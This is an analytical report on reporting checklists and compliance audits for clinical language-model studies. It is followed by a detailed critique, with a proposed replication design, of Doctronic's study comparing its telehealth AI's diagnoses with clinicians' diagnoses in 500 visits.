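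The FDA's 2026 guidance does little to clarify the regulatory status of these products. According to Covington, it does not address consumer-facing tools or AI. Tanna (*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*) points out that the 2019 edition did cover decision support for patients, and that a separate policy on mobile medical apps may be more relevant to these products.

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot may not qualify if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even if patients use it that way. The FDA also largely refrains from regulating low-risk products for healthy living, according to Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*.

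If a chatbot has no authorised plan, a hospital buying it can put similar terms in the contract. The hospital could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a model change, run the frozen test on the new version and hand over the results for each visit. It should also have the right to keep the old version, for as long as the model's supplier offers it, if the new one misses more emergencies.

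## What reporting checklists require and how often studies comply

Most people who judge a clinical AI study never see the team's archive, so they depend on what the authors included in the published paper. A reporting checklist lists the details a paper should contain. Authors fill it in before submission, and reviewers can use it to look for gaps. A completed checklist shows what the authors reported, but it doesn't show whether they ran the study well.

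### What the main checklists require

MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies that measure how accurate language models are in healthcare. Park and colleagues published it in 2024 as an editorial in the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, whose editor-in-chief is one of the five authors. That version mainly covered chatbots that researchers use through a website. The 2025 update by Park and colleagues added items for APIs and for models that researchers run themselves.

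The TRIPOD-LLM checklist covers the whole paper, from the title to the discussion. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was developed through a shortened Delphi process, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds. The checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 32 of the subitems apply to every study.

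*The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted a 2020 checklist for predictive AI and invited comments on GitHub. The adapted version, MI-CLAIM-GEN, also covers models that generate images. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard CONSORT checklist for randomised trials, came out of a formal consensus process in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

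| | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | MI-CLAIM-GEN (2024 preprint) | CONSORT-AI (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How made | Small group of authors, including journal editors | Shortened Delphi process | Researchers' revision of an older checklist | Formal consensus process |
| Studies covered | Accuracy of language models in healthcare | Development, tuning, prompting or evaluation of language models in healthcare | Clinical studies of generative AI | Randomised trials of AI |
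| Version | Name and version, "ideally" with the minor version; date of use for proprietary models | Name, version and last training date; date of use for closed models in evaluations | Every component model, including those used for retrieval | Version of "the AI algorithm" |
| Prompts | Full text of representative prompts, ready to copy | How the team designed them and with what data | Every prompt tested, word for word, with its results | No item |
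| Randomness | Settings, number of runs, how the team combined them, and reliability | Settings and consistency of outputs, where relevant | Seeds and other settings | No item |
| Test-data independence | Any overlap with training or prompt-development data | Sources and dates of the development and test data | Separate data for prompt development and testing, split by patient | No item |
| Data access | Web addresses of test data taken from the internet | Whether data and code are available | A tier, from full sharing to none | How to obtain the AI system or its code |

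The checklists differ most on prompts. A team can satisfy TRIPOD-LLM by describing how it developed its prompts without printing any of them. MI-CLAIM-GEN requires the wording of every prompt tried, including unsuccessful ones, which would show whether a team had picked the best of 20. Miao and colleagues also want teams to develop prompts on separate cases, and note that earlier studies used 5 percent of their data or at least 50 to 100 cases for this.

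None of the four checklists requires authors to share patient records. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a statement that the data aren't available is a valid entry, and the lowest tier of MI-CLAIM-GEN is "no sharing of code or data". A telehealth company could therefore complete every item and still leave outsiders unable to re-run its study.

For the invented study of 500 visits, TRIPOD-LLM would be a sensible framework for the whole paper, with MI-CLEAR-LLM for the details of prompts and repeated runs. MI-CLEAR-LLM isn't enough alone because it has no item on grading. TRIPOD-LLM requires studies to report the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed.

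Two newer checklists overlap with these. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (2025), is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, so it suits products that patients use directly. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) developed REFINE through a Delphi process. It covers language models and other large general-purpose models in medicine, including those that interpret images.

### Why audits disagree about the model version

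Several teams have checked published papers against these checklists or similar criteria. They found that reporting of the model version ranged from nearly perfect to very poor.

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, examined 159 studies published between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals in the top tenth of their specialty by impact factor. Two reviewers compared each paper with the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist and found that 96.9 percent reported a model version. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies published up to December 2024, using items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. They found that only 27.6 percent reported the exact version.

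The two audits probably reached different results because they defined compliance differently. In the first, Ko, Heo and colleagues didn't define "version", so a paper that named only GPT-4 probably passed, whereas the second required the exact version. The criteria differed even though three researchers worked on both audits, one of whom had helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM. The choice of journals may also have contributed, because only the first audit was limited to leading ones. Radiologists aren't simply worse at reporting versions, since all 18 radiology studies in the first audit passed.

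Randomised trials comply even less often. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, assessed 74 reports of 73 trials with 24,150 participants against CONSORT-AI. Only 17 reports (23.0 percent) fully met the item on AI version. Of the 74 reports, 64 appeared in 2025 or 2026, so old papers don't explain the low rate.

This audit was much stricter. The researchers split each checklist item into questions and counted it as reported only if the paper answered every applicable one. For the version item, authors had to give the version, say whether earlier supporting studies had used the same one, and describe and justify any changes during the trial or say there were none. A trial that named an exact snapshot but didn't mention earlier studies would fail. The share of trials that identified their model precisely could therefore be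 higher or lower than 23.0 percent.

### Prompts, randomness and test data

Findings on prompt reporting vary just as widely. Of the radiology papers, 41.1 percent gave the full prompts, 32.9 percent gave only examples and 26.0 percent gave neither. Ko, Heo and colleagues found exact wording in 49.1 percent of papers in leading journals, but they counted any paper that gave at least one element of the wording or syntax.

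The highest figure comes from studies of tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patient cases. They judged that 23 of the studies (74 percent) had either published the exact prompts or given enough detail for others to replicate them. Whether a description is detailed enough is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers used their own unvalidated criteria.

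At the other extreme, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* counted prompt reporting as complete only if a paper gave the system prompt, the user prompts and the model settings. None of the eight studies gave all of this information, five gave part of it and three gave none. A paper that printed its prompts in full but left out the temperature would count as complete in the radiology audit and partial in this one. With only eight studies, mostly of prototypes, the result is also weak evidence about medical AI in general.

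Only 27.0 percent of the trial reports included a system prompt, but researchers sometimes have none to publish. Half of the trials used off-the-shelf products, whose hidden instructions the researchers may never have seen. Those researchers can still report that they added no instructions of their own.

Reporting of randomness is poor in every audit that measured it, even though the criteria differed:

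- In leading journals, 15.1 percent of papers clearly documented how the researchers had handled it.
- In radiology, 22.8 percent gave the number of times the researchers had asked each question. The share that gave settings such as temperature was 16.7 percent according to the paper's table and 13.8 percent according to its text.
- In the tumour-board studies, 3 of 31 fully reported the model's settings and 9 tested whether repeated questions produced the same answer.

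Konzmann and colleagues classed the other 28 tumour-board studies as having partly reported the settings, even though most had left out those that affect how much the answers vary. This omission matters because one of the studies they reviewed found that only 32 percent of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when researchers repeated the same questions about breast cancer patients.

Ko, Heo and colleagues found that only 13.2 percent of papers stated whether the researchers had used any test cases to train the model or develop the prompts. Authors often can't know what a commercial model's training data contained, but they can report which cases they used to write their prompts.

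The typical paper in that audit met 6 of the 14 components of MI-CLEAR-LLM, and none met more than 11. All of the papers came out by June 2024, before Park and colleagues published the checklist that September, so these results don't show that researchers ignored it.

The tumour-board review also covered grading, which is particularly important in concordance studies. Only 8 of the 31 studies reported that the graders didn't know which recommendations came from the AI system, and 14 said the graders did know. Only 4 systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically important ones. In the rest, a small difference in dose could count the same as a wrong treatment.

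### Do checklists change what authors report?

Suh and colleagues compared 124 radiology papers published before TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online on 25 July 2024 with 122 published on or after that date. The share that gave the exact model version rose from 26.6 to 28.7 percent, which could easily be chance, as the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 13. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6 to 30.3 percent. Suh and colleagues don't explain the fall, but papers that printed only examples became more common, possibly because prompts were longer.

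This is weak evidence that checklists don't work, because the comparison came too early. The July 2024 version was a preprint, and the journal version followed in January 2025, after the last paper in the review. Many papers in the "after" group were probably submitted before either checklist was available, a limitation that Suh and colleagues acknowledge.

The trials are a better test because CONSORT-AI had been available since 2020. Only 9 of the 74 reports cited it. Those 9 fully reported 64.0 percent of the applicable items, compared with 46.6 percent for the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, they did better on the items about how people handled the system's inputs and how others could obtain the system or its code, but not on the version item. No item's reporting differed significantly between publication years.

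The gap between 64.0 and 46.6 percent may not be due to the checklist, since authors who look for a checklist may already be more careful. Similarly, in the review of cancer chatbots, the only study that cited a reporting guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, was also the only one that reported its system prompt, but it didn't report the user prompts or the settings.

Journals could make more difference by refusing to review papers submitted without a checklist, but none of these audits tested that. In 2024 the *Korean Journal of Radiology* announced that it would ask authors, reviewers or both to use MI-CLEAR-LLM. Researchers could compare its papers from before and after that date with those in similar journals that didn't make this change.

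Studies of data sharing offer some indirect support for enforcing checklists. As described earlier, researchers obtained data far more often from trials in two journals that required sharing than from papers whose authors had only said they would share. The two groups of papers differed in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap. Enforcing a reporting checklist should be easier than enforcing data sharing, because an editor can see that a prompt is missing before publication but can't tell until afterwards whether researchers will share their data.

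### Why a completed checklist may not be enough

If the telehealth study reports only "GPT-4", it follows the wording of the version item but doesn't identify the exact model tested. Ko, Hwang and colleagues argue that the item is then at fault, not the authors. Newer checklists haven't fully solved this. REFINE's version item gives "5 or GPT-5-2025-08-07" as examples of acceptable entries, but only the second identifies a snapshot. MI-CLEAR-LLM treats reporting the minor version as ideal but doesn't require it.

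CONSORT-AI also refers to "the AI algorithm" in the singular. It was written with systems in mind that researchers normally freeze before a trial begins, such as software that reads X-rays. A single version number can't describe a telehealth product with several components, any of which its maker may update during the trial. MI-CLAIM-GEN handles this better because it covers each component.

Reporting the exact model version still leaves out conditions that affect the answers. Ko, Hwang and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each at five temperature settings. When the model had the physical examination findings, its accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 100 percent at a temperature of 0 and 89.4 percent at 1. The average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to 26.25. Two trials could therefore meet CONSORT-AI's requirement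 to report the version, name the same snapshot, and still test systems that behave quite differently.

Some items fit language models so badly that low compliance reveals little about the authors. The CONSORT-AI item on poor-quality or missing input applied to 72 trial reports, and none fully met it. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for X-rays and reject images below it, but they can't set a similar threshold when a patient types "it burns" and doesn't say whether she has a fever. Ko, Hwang and colleagues suggest that authors instead state which languages and message lengths the system accepts, what clinical information it needs and what users must not enter. If users can type anything, the authors should say so and explain the consequences.

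The auditors counted what papers contained and didn't try to re-run any of the studies, so the audits don't measure reproducibility. Better reporting probably helps, since nobody can re-run a study with an unknown prompt. But a second team can't re-run even a fully reported study if the model has been retired or the team can't access the patient records. A direct test would be to try to re-run 50 well-reported and 50 poorly reported studies on similar tasks, then compare how many in each group produced results within the expected variation.

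Until someone does this, reviewers can make a checklist more useful by testing its entries. They can look up the model name in the provider's documentation to see whether it identifies one snapshot. They can run the published prompt with an invented patient and check whether the model answers in the stated format. If the authors say they ran every case ten times, the results file should contain ten grades per case. REFINE makes these checks easier by having authors enter where in the paper each detail appears.

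Authors can't supply a complete version entry for a commercial model that lacks a precise identifier. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that they report any changes the vendor announced during the study. If the vendor doesn't guarantee a stable version, authors should state this as a limitation.

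## Can the Doctronic study of 500 telehealth visits be replicated?

Doctronic is a New York company with an AI system that interviews patients by text chat before a clinician sees them on video. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' in 500 visits. All eight authors own shares in the company. Doctronic's AI now renews some prescriptions in a Utah pilot, so it matters whether anyone else can check the results.

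### What the researchers did and found

The visits took place in the first week of March 2025 and were mostly ordinary urgent care, with sinusitis, flu and bronchitis the most common problems. The median age was 39, and 53 percent of the patients had two or more chronic conditions. The researchers call the visits consecutive, but they excluded duplicates, incomplete transcripts and visits missing either the AI's or the clinician's notes, and they don't report how many visits this removed. The results probably leave out visits where the patient gave up on the AI interview or the software crashed.

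Each patient first chatted with Doctronic's system, which has over 100 agents, each using a language model for one clinical role. The system then wrote a note in the standard SOAP format, which covers the patient's account (subjective), examination findings (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and plan. It listed at least four diagnoses in each note. The clinician received the note before the video visit and could use or ignore it. The clinician then asked any further questions and wrote a second note.

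An LLM judge later compared the two notes from each visit, using a separate prompt for each of the first four measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's | 405 of 500 (81 percent) |
| At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched | 477 of 500 (95.4 percent) |
| The treatment plans were compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2 percent) |
| Similarity of the two notes, from 0 to 10 | 6.1 on average |
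| The AI's diagnosis or plan had no support in the transcript | 0 of 500 |

One physician then reviewed 97 visits in which the judge had found that the first diagnoses didn't match. The physician favoured the AI in 35 and the clinician in 9, decided that the diagnoses did match in 36, and couldn't choose in 17. The review wasn't blind, because the AI's notes were so uniform that the physician could recognise them after a few pairs. Hayat and colleagues don't state whether the physician was a co-author.

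The basis for the zero in the last row is also unclear. Finding an unsupported diagnosis requires checking the AI's note against the transcript, but the four judge prompts compare only the two notes, and the physician reviewed only the disagreements. The preprint doesn't specify who or what checked the rest.

The study doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed. The preprint server's record for Hayat and colleagues shows one version, submitted on 27 June 2025, and no journal publication. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, lists a copy of *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* with no reviews. That copy's abstract has the same results but omits the claim that the AI matched and sometimes exceeded the clinicians.

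Doctronic describes the study less carefully than the preprint does. According to the company's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025), the evaluators, including the human physicians, didn't know which notes came from the AI. The preprint contradicts this, but the claim was still in the article after an update in July 2026. Doctronic also states that the AI never invented symptoms, whereas the researchers defined hallucinations as unsupported diagnoses or treatments.

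### What the preprint discloses

| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Number of agents and a general description | Base models, versions, prompts, settings and the way the agents work together |
| LLM judge | The name "GPT-4.0" and four prompts, word for word | Snapshot, settings, dates and the code that reads the verdict |
| Judge runs | A "consensus" of several runs | Number of runs, the rule for combining them and how often they differed |
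| Check of the judge | People looked at randomly chosen pairs of notes | Number of pairs, the results and whether the pairs came from the 500 visits |
| Selection of visits | Dates and reasons for exclusion | Number excluded for each reason |
| Physician's review | Total for each verdict | Instructions, ties to the company and the verdict on each visit |
| Records and outputs | Four pairs of notes | The other 496 pairs, all the transcripts and all the individual grades |

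The paper prints the judge's grading prompts in full, which is good practice. Only 41 percent of the radiology papers in the audit described earlier did the same with their prompts. But the paper omits the prompts that produced the diagnoses and doesn't name the models that Doctronic's agents used.

The name "GPT-4.0" is also imprecise, since it could mean any snapshot of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If the model was GPT-4o, researchers can try the four prompts on it only until January 2027.

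The researchers describe the records as fully de-identified, with no link back to the patients, so nobody can use this dataset to find out whether a patient got better or to check an odd note against the original. Doctronic may be able to reassemble the same visits from its own systems, because it knows the dates and the selection rules.

### How the judge prompts affect the results

The 99.2 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a compatible plan. Under one rule in the prompt, two plans are consistent even if only one includes a test before treatment, as long as they "agree on the final treatment approach".

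One of the four printed examples shows the effect. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI listed a viral throat infection first and recommended a strep test, with amoxicillin only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, diagnosed the woman with it too and decided to treat it. The judge marked the plans as consistent, although the woman would take an antibiotic immediately under the clinician's plan and might never take one under the AI's.

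In the same example, the clinician's plan records only that the clinician went over the "plan of care from intake" with the patient, without specifying any treatment. The intake was the AI's interview and note, so the judge was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself.

Another rule counts two plans as consistent if one contains all the key elements of the other plus more. This favours long plans like the AI's. For the woman with the sore throat, the AI's plan covered three tests, a painkiller, an antibiotic in case of strep and rehydration for her stomach. A clinician who chose almost any one of these would have been counted as agreeing with the AI.

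The researchers could measure how lenient the prompt is by pairing each AI note with a clinician's note about a different patient who had a similar complaint. The original 99.2 percent would mean very little if the judge still accepted 90 percent of the plans, but it would be much more convincing if the judge accepted only 30 percent. The same control would help interpret the similarity of the notes' embeddings, which averaged 0.89 with a biomedical model, because the preprint has no figure for unrelated notes.

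The judge also made mistakes in the other direction. In a second example, a man with acid reflux had trouble swallowing. Both plans included an endoscopy and an acid-reducing drug, and the AI's also included blood tests and scans. The judge marked the plans as inconsistent, although they should count as consistent under the rule about extra elements. At least one of the four disagreements on treatment therefore looks like an error by the judge.

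This prompt also gives conflicting instructions. It tells the judge to give its reasoning and begin with a side-by-side comparison of the diagnoses, but also to "respond with only the code". If the judge wrote only the code, it had no space to work through the comparison first. If it also wrote a comparison, the result depends on how the software extracted the verdict from the text, and the source code for that step isn't public.

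The prompts for diagnoses are similarly broad. They allow "lower back pain" to match sciatica and "leg swelling" to match deep vein thrombosis, a potentially dangerous blood clot. A clinician who writes "leg swelling" may have considered a clot and ruled it out. Yet the judge was often stricter than its instructions. It rejected "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis" as a match, although the prompt allows one diagnosis to be a more specific form of the other.

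A third example suggests that the judge applied the rules inconsistently. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and the AI's first diagnosis was kidney stones, which cause it. The judge rejected this match under the prompt for first diagnoses, but it accepted "flank pain" as a match for at least one of the AI's top four diagnoses under a prompt with nearly the same criteria. The saved runs might show whether its answers varied between runs.

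The similarity prompt states that Doctronic wrote one of the notes and a human clinician wrote the other, so this part of the grading wasn't blind. With the other prompts, the judge could probably have inferred who wrote each note from phrases such as "evaluated via Video" in the clinicians' notes.

On the prompt's scale, scores from 4 to 6 mean "moderate differences" and scores from 7 to 9 mean that the notes are clinically very aligned. The average of 6.1 is therefore much less impressive than 99.2 percent, although both figures describe the same 500 pairs. The score also doesn't closely track whether the diagnoses match. The man with reflux had matching first diagnoses but a score of 3, while the woman with the sore throat had different first diagnoses but a score of 8.

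The same prompt produced a complexity rating for each case. Only 3 percent of the visits, or about 15, scored above 6, so the study provides little evidence about difficult cases. The results table defines low complexity as below 3 and moderate as 4 to 6, which omits a score of exactly 3.

### Checking the arithmetic

A total of 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95 mismatches, but the physician reviewed 97. The counts for the four verdicts add up to 97, so that number is probably right. If so, the judge found 403 matches, or 80.6 percent, which also rounds to 81. Someone may have calculated 405 from the rounded percentage.

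Adding the 36 matches that the judge missed to the 405 it accepted gives 441 of 500, or 88 percent. Starting from 403 gives 439, which is also 88 percent. But this corrects only for missed matches. The preprint describes no review of the pairs that the judge accepted in the final results, and some of them may have been false matches. If 5 percent of the 405 were false, the corrected figure would be 84 percent. If 9 percent were false, it would be back at 81 percent. The correction formula for LLM judges can't be used here because it requires the judge's specificity, which nobody has measured.

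The top-four result has a similar problem. The AI and the clinician had no diagnosis in common in 23 visits. According to the preprint, the plans still agreed in 19 of these, which is 23 minus the four visits with incompatible plans. But two of those four are among the printed examples, and both had a match in the top four, so neither is among the 23. At most two of the 23 visits can therefore have had incompatible plans, so the plans must have agreed in at least 21.

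Some of the text also describes the results more favourably than the data support. In the abstract, the researchers call the diagnoses equivalent in all 53 disagreements where neither side was better, but the reviewing physician found the same diagnosis in only 36 and couldn't decide in the other 17. In the discussion, they attribute the review to "board-certified clinicians", while the methods and results mention one physician. They also refer to statistical analyses confirming that the results hold across demographic groups, but the preprint reports no agreement rates by age or sex.

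The lists of diagnoses have small discrepancies too. Flu appears 20 times in one table and 22 in another, and bronchitis appears 17 times in one and 18 in the other. "Urinary tract infection" has two entries, one with the abbreviation "UTI" added, so the reported total of over 100 diagnostic categories may include duplicates.

None of these slips changes the overall finding of high agreement. A public file with one row per visit would have let readers resolve most of them in minutes.

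### How the AI's notes may have influenced the clinicians

A bigger problem is that the clinicians had the AI's answer before they gave their own. People who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the agreement between the clinicians and the AI.

The printed examples contain signs that the clinicians relied on the AI's work. All four clinicians' notes refer to the intake for part of the patient's history. In the example of a woman with oral thrush, the clinician's prescription repeats the AI's almost word for word, including "4-6 mL swished and swallowed four times daily", except that the AI suggested 7 to 14 days and the clinician chose 14. The clinician may well have agreed with the treatment, but this isn't an independent second opinion.

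Experiments show that the effect can be large. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer exam-style questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 64.6 percent of the time. When they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases. Overall, the advice still raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

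Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

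These experiments used test questions and images, so their figures don't carry over directly to video visits, but they can still show how much anchoring might matter. Suppose Doctronic's clinicians would have matched the AI's first diagnosis in 70 percent of visits without seeing its note. If reading the note then led them to adopt the AI's diagnosis in 35 percent of the remaining visits, agreement would have been 80.5 percent, very close to the published result.

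The clinicians didn't copy everything, since they recorded a different first diagnosis in 61 visits even after subtracting the 36 missed matches. They could also ask questions that the AI hadn't, as with the daughter's strep, and the extra information would have lowered the agreement. Anchoring probably had the larger effect, but this can't be confirmed because the study had no group of clinicians who worked without the AI's note.

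The notes also affected the physician's review of the disagreements, because the physician assessed, among other things, how complete each note was. A clinician who writes "see intake" instead of repeating the history produces a shorter note that looks less thorough beside the AI's. Some of the 35 verdicts for the AI may therefore reflect better documentation rather than a better diagnosis. In the flank-pain example, the physician preferred the AI's note, which recommended urine tests and a CT scan, to the clinician's advice to take ibuprofen and watch for blood or fever. Without knowing what happened to the patient, nobody can tell whether she needed the scan.

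### Why having the records would not be enough

If Doctronic gave a university team all 500 transcripts and both sets of notes, the team could regrade the notes and, with the company's help, have the original system write new ones from the saved transcripts. The new notes would show how much this final step varies between runs. The team couldn't repeat the interviews, because nobody can ask the patients again about the symptoms they had in March 2025.

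If the team tested a different AI system on the same patients' transcripts, the result would partly measure Doctronic's interviewing. Each transcript contains the answers to questions that Doctronic's agents asked, so the other system would benefit from their good questions but lack any information they failed to ask for.

*Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven language models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every model's accuracy was between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points lower when it had to conduct the encounter itself than when it received the case information at the start. GPT Luna 6 diagnosed 56.3 percent of cases correctly from another model's transcripts, more than the 54.4 percent achieved by the model that had asked the questions, but it ranked only third when it had to gather the evidence itself. Testing it on saved transcripts alone would have overestimated how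 well it could run a visit.

Replaying the patients' messages one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise such tests for fixing the conversation before the tested model has responded. If the new system asks about sick relatives, the next saved message may be about the patient's allergies.

The team could instead have a language model play the patient. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 417 real online consultations from China and 579 cases from published reports and teaching materials. It turned each one into a script with the medical facts, the patient's way of speaking and the concerns the patient would raise. A new system can then ask its own questions. The scripts from real consultations aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat that part.

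A simulated patient also has only the information in its script. Doctronic's transcript for the woman with the sore throat apparently didn't mention her daughter, a detail that only the clinician recorded. If neither the AI nor the clinician asked about something, the simulator has to answer "I don't know" or make something up.

Adding facts from the clinicians' notes would fill some gaps but could reveal the diagnosis, because clinicians write their notes after making it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) tested six AI agents on 1,053 hospital cases, using either the history written at discharge or a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The discharge history raised the agents' average accuracy by about 11 to 14 percentage points. In a telehealth script, a sentence such as "Centor score 3" would be a similar giveaway, since clinicians use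 that score to judge how likely strep is.

The reference standard would also be a problem, because the clinicians diagnosed these patients after reading Doctronic's list of possibilities, and their notes refer to its interview. A different system would have to match diagnoses that Doctronic had helped to shape, so it could score lower than Doctronic even if it were just as good at diagnosis.

### Stated limits and a verdict

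Hayat and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. They write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy" and that they didn't use follow-up to establish whether the AI or the clinicians were right. Besides anchoring and the clinicians' extra information, they mention that the LLM judge may have made mistakes and that the results may not apply outside English-language telehealth in the United States. They recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the AI's note and following patients after the visit.

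Some of the study's conclusions go beyond its evidence, such as the claim that Doctronic can diagnose almost every patient accurately and plan safe treatment without human help. Agreement between Doctronic and clinicians can't establish that its diagnoses were accurate. A clinician also saw every patient after the AI did, so the study contains no evidence about patients who followed the AI's plan without that check.

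Outsiders can't recompute the results, because the grades for individual visits aren't public. They can check only whether the printed totals are consistent. Doctronic could fix this with little effort by releasing a table with a random code for each visit, the judge's verdict from every run and the physician's verdict. The table needn't contain any text from the records.

A full re-run is impossible, even for Doctronic, because the patients can't repeat their interviews. The company could re-run the later steps if it has kept the transcripts and the agents' prompts and still has access to the exact models, some of which may no longer be available. Anyone with the notes could re-run the grading with the published prompts, but they couldn't be sure they were using the same judge model. For now, outsiders can do this only for the four printed pairs of notes.

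The study can be replicated with new patients, because its claim that the AI and clinicians usually agree isn't specific to the original 500. A replication would also need Doctronic's cooperation. Copying the original design would be a mistake, because the clinicians read the AI's note first. If they did so again, another finding of 81 percent agreement wouldn't show how much of that agreement the note had caused.

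### A feasible replication

A study in a Boston primary care clinic has shown that much of a better design is workable. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients chat with Google's medical system AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. They registered the study in advance, did not show the clinicians AMIE's treatment plans, and established the final diagnoses from patients' charts eight weeks later. AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the visit.

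That study had weaknesses that a Doctronic replication should avoid. The clinicians received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. In 57 percent of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had seen AMIE's material, the clinician said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model because the system was responding slowly. They also kept the prompts private.

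An independent university team could run the replication with Doctronic as follows:

1. Register the protocol and include every adult who starts an AI interview. Report how many people stop before the end and why.
2. Randomly assign each visit to one of two arrangements. In one, the clinician reads the AI's note first, as in 2025. In the other, the clinician talks to the patient and records a diagnosis and plan before the software reveals the note. The clinician can then revise the plan, so the patient still benefits from anything the AI noticed. Patients in both groups shouldn't see the AI's diagnoses before the visit, since they might repeat them.
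3. Keep the system unchanged, or at least record the version of every agent for each visit. Generate the AI's note ten times from each saved transcript to measure how much it varies, but use the first one for the main result.
4. Put all the notes into the same format, with the same number of diagnoses and no references to the intake. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar, then asked their graders to guess which answers came from AMIE. The graders guessed in 84 percent of cases and were right in 59 percent of all cases, or about 70 percent of their guesses. The reformatting therefore made the source harder to recognise without hiding it completely, and a new study should report the same check.
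5. Have at least two outside clinicians grade every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. They should answer separate questions about the diagnosis, the drug, any test needed before treatment and the urgency of any referral. The team can also run Doctronic's published judge prompts on the new notes, so that it has a figure to set beside the original 81 and 99.2 percent.
6. Contact the patients after eight weeks and, with their permission, check their records for test results, new diagnoses and emergency visits. A panel that hasn't seen the AI's answers then decides on the most likely final diagnosis. The team can measure both the AI and the clinicians against it.

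With 500 visits in each group, the margin of error for the difference in agreement would be about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a drop from 81 to 71 percent. Doctronic collected its original 500 visits in a week, but patients would now have to give consent. About a tenth of the Boston clinic's urgent care visits led to enrolment. At that rate and Doctronic's 2025 volume, the team would need around 20 weeks to recruit 1,000 patients. Recruitment might go faster because the Boston patients needed a computer and had to let a physician watch the chat, while Doctronic's patients already start with an AI interview.

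Follow-up would be the hardest part. Even at the Boston clinic, a test confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 patients. Many telehealth patients have colds or rashes that clear up without a test, and others go to a doctor whose records the team can't see. For these patients, the panel's decision would still rest mainly on what the patient and clinician said during the visit. The team should therefore report accuracy separately for patients with test results.

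If agreement is about 80 percent in both groups, anchoring had little effect on the diagnoses and the original result holds up well. If it drops to 70 percent among clinicians who hadn't seen the note, the 2025 figure overstated how often the AI and clinicians would independently reach the same diagnosis. The final diagnoses would then help show whether the note had been leading clinicians towards the right answer or away from it.

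## Do other telehealth data confirm the Doctronic result?

Two other sets of telehealth data are relevant to the claim that Doctronic's AI usually agrees with clinicians, but neither is a replication. The first is from a test of another company's system, under a much stricter rule, at a virtual urgent care clinic that the Los Angeles hospital system Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. The second is from a pilot in Utah, where Doctronic's own AI has a different task, renewing prescriptions.

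### The Cedars-Sinai and K Health study

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (April 2025), Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined visits in which patients answered about 25 questions by chat before seeing a physician on video. K Health's software used the answers and the patient's medical record to rank possible diagnoses and recommend prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. Physicians had to scroll down to see these recommendations during the visit, and the researchers don't know how often they did.

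The software uses several smaller machine-learning models, trained on telehealth records, and rules based on medical guidelines, rather than a language model. It withholds its other recommendations when its confidence is too low to determine whether the patient needs an emergency department.

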